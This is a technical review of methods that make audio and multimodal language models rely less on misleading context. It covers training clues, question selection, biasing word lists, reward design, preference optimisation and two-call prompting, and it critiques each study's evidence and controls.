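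Noise makes good context more valuable. In the earlier break-even example, suppose that noise cuts the sound-only model's accuracy from 80% to 50%. The context model's accuracy also falls, to 90% with right context and 5% with wrong context. The context now has to be right only 53% of the time for the context model to do better, compared with 80% before. If the record is right 95% of the time, the sound-only model would get 500 of 1,000 names wrong, while the context model would get about 143 wrong.

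Even then, the context model's transcript is a poor check on the record, because it repeats 95% of the record's mistakes. If the transcript marked which words came mainly from the record, readers could use those words without mistaking them for independent confirmation.

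## How can a model keep the benefit of context and still perceive faithfully?

A recogniser that ignores context will pass any test in which all the context is misleading, so researchers also have to measure accuracy with helpful context and with none to find out whether a remedy keeps the benefit of context. In the invented test described earlier, Model A wrote 80% of names correctly without a list, 98% with a helpful list and 44% with a misleading one. If a remedy brings accuracy to 80% with either list, the model has stopped using lists. If accuracy becomes 97% with a helpful list and 78% with a misleading one, the model still uses good lists and is misled much less by bad ones. When Wang, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mismatched text, the result on emotion was closer to the first outcome, as the model lost about two thirds of the benefit of true text.

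### Clues that leave out the answer

Zhang and colleagues measured how much three models gain from copying. They tested each model with no context, with the correct answer in the prompt, and with a wrong answer in the prompt. The first two columns combine several tasks, and the last covers only a transcription task.

| Model | Score without context | Score with the answer supplied | Wrong answers copied |
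|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 65.6% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 53.4% | 96.8% | 99.8% |
| Ming-flash-omni-2.0 | 40.1% | 91.1% | 47.0% |

Supplying the answer raised scores by 28 to 51 points, but the models also scored 100% when the audio was silent, so the gain doesn't show that they perceived the audio better. Ming's lower copying rate doesn't show this either, since Zhang and colleagues attribute it mainly to the model's failure to follow the answer format.

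One remedy is to give the model clues that direct it to part of the recording. When two people talk at once in a noisy room, software first separates their voices, and a speech recogniser writes a rough draft of what each person said. Each clue contains half of a draft's content words and up to four words from other recordings, in random order. A filter removes any clue that contains an answer the model could copy, and a gate supplies clues only when it detects overlapping voices or loud noise.

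The team also set a silent-audio criterion. A good transcription clue should leave the model with an error rate of at least 100% when silence replaces the recording:

error rate (silence + clue) ≥ 100%

The clues were tested as a group, and none were rejected individually. On silence, the models' score on transcribing speech and counting speakers fell to 0%, so the clues couldn't replace the recording. But the clues still contain half of the content words in the answer, and a model may copy these into its transcript when the recording has sound. Supplying a clue from a different recording would show how often this happens.

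The team then fine-tuned each model on recordings, including clues where the gate supplied them, and tested it on 150 recordings of overlapping, noisy speech. The table shows word error rates, averaged over speakers and capped at 100% per recording.

| Model | No clue, before → after training | Clue supplied, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.7% → 9.2% | 26.4% → 9.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 65.8% → 14.0% | 62.6% → 22.5% |
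| Ming-flash-omni-2.0 | 71.1% → 15.0% | 72.1% → 14.7% |

Zhang and colleagues call the improvement internalisation because it remains after they remove the clues. But any successful fine-tuning would leave an improvement in the weights. Showing that the clues caused it requires a comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same recordings without them, and the paper's main text reports no such control. Moure and colleagues ran that control with clinical profiles and found that training on recordings alone accounted for about 99% of the improvement.

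Another result suggests that practice with overlapping speech may be enough. The model in *SALMONN-2*, trained on 260 hours of such speech without clues, had an error rate of 8.8% on two-speaker mixtures, while six other open models had rates between 44% and 68%. The test recordings differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so this result can't replace the missing control.

The clues themselves helped little in these tests. Before training, they lowered one model's error rate by three points and slightly raised the error rates of the other two. After training, they made no real difference to two models and raised MiniCPM-o's error rate by 8.5 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to MiniCPM-o having seen clues in training only when the gate supplied them. This explanation is puzzling because every test recording has the overlap and noise that should trigger the gate. The main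 text doesn't report how often the trained models copy a wrong answer, so it is unclear whether the training reduced perception bypass.

A clue can also do harm by narrowing the task. In longer recordings with both clear and difficult stretches, a clue with a time window cut the share of clear speech that Qwen3-Omni transcribed from 97.6% to 73.5%. Adding an instruction to transcribe the whole recording restored the share to 97.6%.

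In a separate experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to teach the models to label a recording "complex" or "clean" before transcribing it, with separate rewards for the label and the transcript. Training one version of MiniCPM-o mainly for accurate transcripts lowered its error rate without clues from 58.5% to 44.4%, but adding a clue built from the first four seconds raised it to 50.9%. A second version, rewarded more for correct labels, had an error rate of 55.5% without clues and 47.0% with the four-second clue. So the first version became better at working from sound, while the second improved less but kept some benefit from clues. With only 55 test recordings, chance could explain part of the difference.

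### Choosing questions that need the sound

A model can learn to neglect sound from training questions that it can answer without listening. He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, looked for such questions in AudioMCQ, their set of 571,118 multiple-choice questions about audio. They first ran five models on three standard tests with the audio replaced by silence. Average accuracy was 49.8% on MMAU's smaller test set, 36.6% on MMAR and 37.8% on MMSU, compared with 25–29% for guessing. The MMAR average should probably be 35.4%, because the paper gives two overall scores for one model, and the higher score doesn't match that model's results by question type.

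They then had three models answer every AudioMCQ question with 30 seconds of silence in place of the audio. Questions that at least two models answered correctly went into a "weak audio-contribution" group, and the rest went into a "strong" one. The weak group held 54.8% of the questions, even though they were generated with instructions that only a listener should be able to answer them. A language model classified 31.1% of the weak questions as revealing the answer in their wording, and the rest as needing only general knowledge.

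The sorting is approximate. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would be right on about 16% of the questions, so some weak questions probably need the sound. The strong group will also tend to include more questions with wrong answer keys, since models can't easily guess a wrong key from the text.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni first with supervised fine-tuning, then with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the better ones more likely.

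| Fine-tuning questions | GRPO questions | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.0% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| All | None | 75.0% | 64.6% | 64.0% |
| None | All | 75.4% | 63.0% | 70.2% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 74.4% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| Mixed | Strong only | 75.1% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| Weak only | Strong only | 75.6% | 65.3% | 69.3% |

The fourth and fifth rows give the clearest comparison, because those two models share the same fine-tuning stage. Using only strong questions for GRPO added 0.7, 2.1 and 2.5 points. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training on AudioMCQ rather than from choosing strong questions. The 2.1-point gain on MMAR amounts to 21 questions and could be chance. The gain on MMSU is less likely to be, because that benchmark has 5,000 questions. He and colleagues also report that GRPO on mixed questions barely improved, or even lowered,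 accuracy on the strong questions in MMAR and MMSU, whereas GRPO on strong questions raised it.

Selecting data this way can protect a model's ability to perceive audio, but it doesn't train the model to handle misleading context. The text of a strong question contains no useful clue, so the model can learn that text is sometimes uninformative, but not that a confident statement about the recording may be false. The earlier calculation for context dropout leads to a similar prediction. He and colleagues did not test their models with misleading context.

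### Lists with unspoken and missing words

Speech recognisers need lists of words to recognise rare names, so their developers can't simply remove the lists. SALMONN-2 trained with lists that included random words and sometimes left out a word spoken in the recording. If a recording contained no rare words, every word on its list was irrelevant. Most entries also came with a synthetic recording of the word, since spelling can be a poor guide to how a foreign name sounds.

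The table shows error rates on speech from the GigaSpeech collection. About 63% of the test recordings contain none of the listed words, so the last column also reflects how well a system ignores an irrelevant list.

| System | B-WER, no list | B-WER, 20 words | B-WER, 100 words | U-WER, no list → 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-2 without list training | 15.5% | 12.2% | 15.6% | 9.0% → 8.8% |
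| SALMONN-2 with list training | 15.4% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% → 8.6% |
| The same, with pronunciations | 15.4% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 8.9% → 8.5% |
| MOSS-Audio | 15.2% | 9.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% → 9.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 15.8% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 9.3% → 19.7% |

List training made long lists useful. With 100 words, the trained version made almost half as many errors on listed words as the version without list training, and no more errors on other words. Adding pronunciations to the list reduced errors slightly further. Without list training, adding pronunciations increased errors, and the overall error rate reached 57.3% with 100 entries.

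This comparison covers the whole training method, so it can't show how much the random words or the missing words contributed. It also doesn't test similar-sounding wrong entries. Recorded pronunciations might help the model reject these entries by letting it compare two sounds, but they might also make the model more likely to choose such entries.

*RLBR* uses a reward to make the model pay more attention to listed words. After supervised fine-tuning with lists, Phi-4-Multimodal transcribes each recording eight times, and GRPO favours the transcripts with the highest reward:

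reward = −(edits to the whole transcript + λ × edits to the listed words that were spoken)

The researchers set λ to 5. The table shows B-WER on the harder part of the LibriSpeech audiobooks. Each list contained the spoken rare words plus the given number of random ones.

| Random words on the list | Fine-tuned only | With RLBR |
|---|---|---|
| No list at all | 17.20% | 17.37% |
| 100 | 2.94% | 2.11% |
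| 500 | 5.17% | 3.24% |
| 1,000 | 6.41% | 4.04% |

Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning rather than the extra weight on listed words. With 500 random words, GRPO with λ at 0, which counts all errors equally, lowered B-WER from 5.17% to 4.06%. Raising λ to 5 lowered it further to 3.74%, and other changes to the method account for the rest of the gain. The slight increase without a list is consistent with the model coming to depend on lists, but it is too small to establish that.

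The reward could encourage over-biasing, because it treats the two possible mistakes differently. Suppose the list contains "Exane" and the model can't tell whether the speaker said "Exane" or "exam". Writing "exam" for a spoken "Exane" costs one ordinary edit plus five for the listed word, while writing "Exane" for a spoken "exam" costs one. If p is the probability that the speaker said "Exane", writing the name is the better choice when:

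1 − p < 6p

This is true whenever p exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. That threshold may be right for a user who needs every name, but a transcript written this way will contain some names that nobody said.

The tests show no sign of this problem, since U-WER changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition. However, random words seldom sound enough like the speech to reach a probability of 14%, and the test lists always contained the rare words the speaker used. A list that contains a similar-sounding wrong name but not the right one would test this reward much better.

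### Preferring the answer that fits the recording

Preference training can also penalise a model for giving the same answer when the sound changes. Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Qwen2-Audio with a three-part loss. The first part is ordinary DPO. The second trains the model to favour the right answer more when it is paired with the intact recording than with an altered one. The third stops the probability of the right answer from falling, which DPO alone allows as long as the wrong answer's probability falls further.

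Accuracy rose from 56.0% to 70.0% on questions from the DCASE 2025 challenge, and from 55.6% to 83.0% on yes-or-no questions about whether a sound occurs. The contrast between recordings seems to explain little of this improvement. On DCASE validation questions, the full method reached 71.4% and a version without the contrast reached 68.9%, so about 84% of the improvement over the untrained model didn't need the contrast. The team trained and tested on the same kinds of question, so the model may have learned mostly how to answer them.

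The choice of alterations also raises doubts about what the model learns from the contrast. The team tried silence, added noise, reversed sound, and gaps in time or pitch range. Playing a recording backwards usually doesn't change the correct answer to whether a dog barks. When no dog barks, "no" is also the correct answer for silence. In those cases, the contrast lowers the probability of a correct answer. Reversal still gave the best result on the yes-or-no questions, and each alteration used alone scored between 66.6% and 67.4% on the DCASE test. If the contrast accounted for most of the improvement, one would expect silence and a reversed recording to differ more.

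Replacing the sound with sound from another clip avoids part of this problem, because the original description is then wrong. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) uses such swaps in Audio-Contrastive Preference Optimization (ACPO), a method for models that take in video with sound. Here the picture misleads the model about the sound. In one example, the video shows frogs while the soundtrack has a woman speaking and a cat meowing, and every baseline model described croaking. In another test, giving a model more video frames lowered its accuracy on questions about the sound from 76.8% to 74.0%. Adding sound did not lower accuracy on questions about the picture.

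ACPO uses two kinds of preference pair:

1. The model receives the frog video with the other soundtrack and a request to describe what it hears. Training prefers a description of the woman and the cat to a description of the frogs.
2. The model receives the frog video with either its own soundtrack or the other one. Training prefers the frog clip's original caption with the original soundtrack.

In the first kind of pair, the picture is always misleading about the sound. A model trained on these pairs alone could learn to ignore the picture whenever it is asked about sound, even when a visible dog is barking. The second kind counteracts this by making the caption more probable when picture and sound agree.

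Baid and colleagues made the pairs from 5,000 clips, added others from earlier work, and trained only the audio projector. They report that three models described sound better and invented fewer sounds, while keeping their general abilities. But Billa's training of Ultravox's projector made the model follow text more often, so training the projector doesn't by itself improve a model's perception of sound. The training examples and the loss also matter.

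The evaluation includes 400 clips with the original soundtrack and 400 with a swapped one. A model that learned to ignore the picture could do well on the swapped clips but might lose accuracy on the originals, where the picture is useful. This makes the design a good example for tests of text and sound, though ACPO's results concern pictures and don't show that ACPO would help a recogniser resist a wrong word list.

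### Looking before reading

A developer can withhold the text until the model has described its input, which requires no training. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this with images. In the first call, the model receives the image and the question, and writes a description with a confidence score. In the second, it receives the question, the description and the text, but not the image. The second prompt favours the description over the text if they conflict and confidence is above 0.7. It allows the model to rely on the text if confidence is below 0.4 or the description states that the relevant detail isn't visible.

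The main test used 499 images of unexpected scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave, each paired with a false sentence describing the ordinary version of the scene. The table shows accuracy in five conditions. In the third condition, the researchers scored the description from the first call as the answer.

| Model | Image alone | Image and text together | Description only, text hidden | Two calls, text in both | Two calls, text hidden from the first |
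|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 49.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 54.9% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 35.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 39.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 48.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

The last two columns differ only in whether the first call sees the text. Hiding it raised GPT-5.1's score by 20.5 points and four other models' scores by 3.5 to 8.2, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's by 5.2. Kimi-K2.5 did best, at 68.3%, with a single call that included the text and a strong instruction to prefer the image. Qwen3-VL Instruct did best when it received everything at once, with a milder instruction.

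For GPT-5.1, the instructions mattered more than hiding the text. A simpler two-call method without the rules for preferring the description reached only 11.8%, while a single call that asked the model to list the evidence from the image and from the text before answering reached 73.5%.

Better protection against false text probably explains only part of the rise from 7.9% to 84.2%. Protection alone should return accuracy to about its level without text, which was 26.3% for GPT-5.1, so the other 58 points must have another source. False text also raised the other five models' accuracy above their image-only results, which misleading context shouldn't do.

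Part of the gain may come from telling the models to answer according to the image rather than what is usually true. Many of the questions ask what is usual, such as "What food is usually heated in a microwave?" The benchmark counts "ice cream" as correct because the image shows ice cream, but "leftovers" is a reasonable answer to the question as written. The prompts with text told the models to prioritise the image when the sources conflict, but the prompt with the image alone did not. The two-call prompts emphasised the image even more.

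The results with true text support this explanation. When the text accurately described the unusual scene, GPT-5.1 scored only 17.8%, although the image and the text both supported the benchmark's answer. Lai and Huang treat this as interference from true text, but a model that took the question literally would score just as badly.

The ranking of the methods also changed when GPT-4o wrote new material for 100 of the images. With this material, GPT-5.1 was 68.0% accurate when given the image and false text together, and the two-call method raised its accuracy to 85.0%. The other three models in this test scored 4 to 16 points higher when given everything at once than with two calls. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true text rose to 93.0%, which suggests that the false sentences were not the only change.

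Lai and Huang tested helpful and irrelevant context as well as misleading context. When the text was true, all six models scored 8.4 to 61.5 points higher on the unusual images with two calls than with one. With irrelevant text, Qwen3-VL Instruct lost 11.2 points and Kimi-K2.5 lost 4.1. So the method does more than make models ignore text, though the problem with the questions affects all these figures.

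The study did not test the method with sound. With speech, as with images, the second call couldn't recover a detail that the description left out. In one case, Qwen3-VL Instruct correctly reported a rabbit-shaped tag when given everything at once, but with two calls it answered that the tag was rectangular or square. Similarly, if a recogniser first wrote "Quenouille" as some other French-sounding word, the second call would have to guess from the spelling whether the listed name fits. The method might therefore help least with rare names, even though context is most useful for them. Giving the second call the recording, or several candidate transcripts with their probabilities, could reduce the loss.

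### Costs, requirements and tests

The methods require a developer's resources at different stages. The table also shows whether researchers tested helpful and misleading context after applying each method.

| Method | Extra work | What the developer needs | Helpful context tested | Misleading context tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues in training (Zhang and colleagues) | Building clues and fine-tuning; none in use if clues are left out | Transcripts of difficult recordings | Yes, with little benefit | No, only before training |
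| Questions that need sound (He and colleagues) | Three models answer every question on silence, then training | A large set of questions with answers | No | No |
| Padded and incomplete lists (*SALMONN-2*) | Training with lists; longer prompts in use | Transcripts and a vocabulary of rare words | Yes | No, random words only |
| Reward for listed words (*RLBR*) | Fine-tuning, then eight transcripts per recording in training | Transcripts with the listed words marked | Yes | No, random words only |
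| Intact and altered sound (Cosgrove and colleagues) | Training on altered copies of each recording | Questions with right and wrong answers | No | No |
| Swapped soundtracks (Baid and colleagues) | Training the audio projector | Separate captions for picture and sound | Yes, matching video | Yes, mismatched video |
| Two calls (Lai and Huang) | About 1.5 times the response time | Access to the model, and some test cases | Yes, with images | Yes, with images |

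None of these seven methods has results with both helpful and misleading text beside a recording, but two remedies from earlier sections do. The decoding correction in *Beyond Text Following* lost little accuracy with true text, and Li, Tang and colleagues' training on faulty histories preserved the benefit of correct ones. Guo and colleagues' preference training on recognition errors provides part of this comparison, since they tested it with the model's own history and with irrelevant history.

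The training methods require access to the model's weights and training examples similar to the inputs it will process. They also set one level of trust for all later context, although one clinic's medication lists may be right 95% of the time and another's 70%. The two-call method is easier to adjust, because a developer can change the second prompt without retraining. That prompt could state how often a given clinic's lists have been right. Lai and Huang's version doesn't include this, and its rules depend only on the first call's confidence.

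Choosing the better method for each question is hard. When Lai and Huang used a simple rule to decide between one call and two, accuracy averaged 71.3% over five models, compared with 75.3% when they always used two. A perfect choice for each question would have reached 82.2%. They recommend testing both methods on a small set of cases, using the intended model and source of text.

The first of the two calls also produces a transcript that the notes haven't influenced. A pharmacist could read the second transcript for accuracy and compare the first with the prescription. If the first has "fifteen" and the second has "fifty", the pharmacist can see which word the notes changed and replay that part of the recording.
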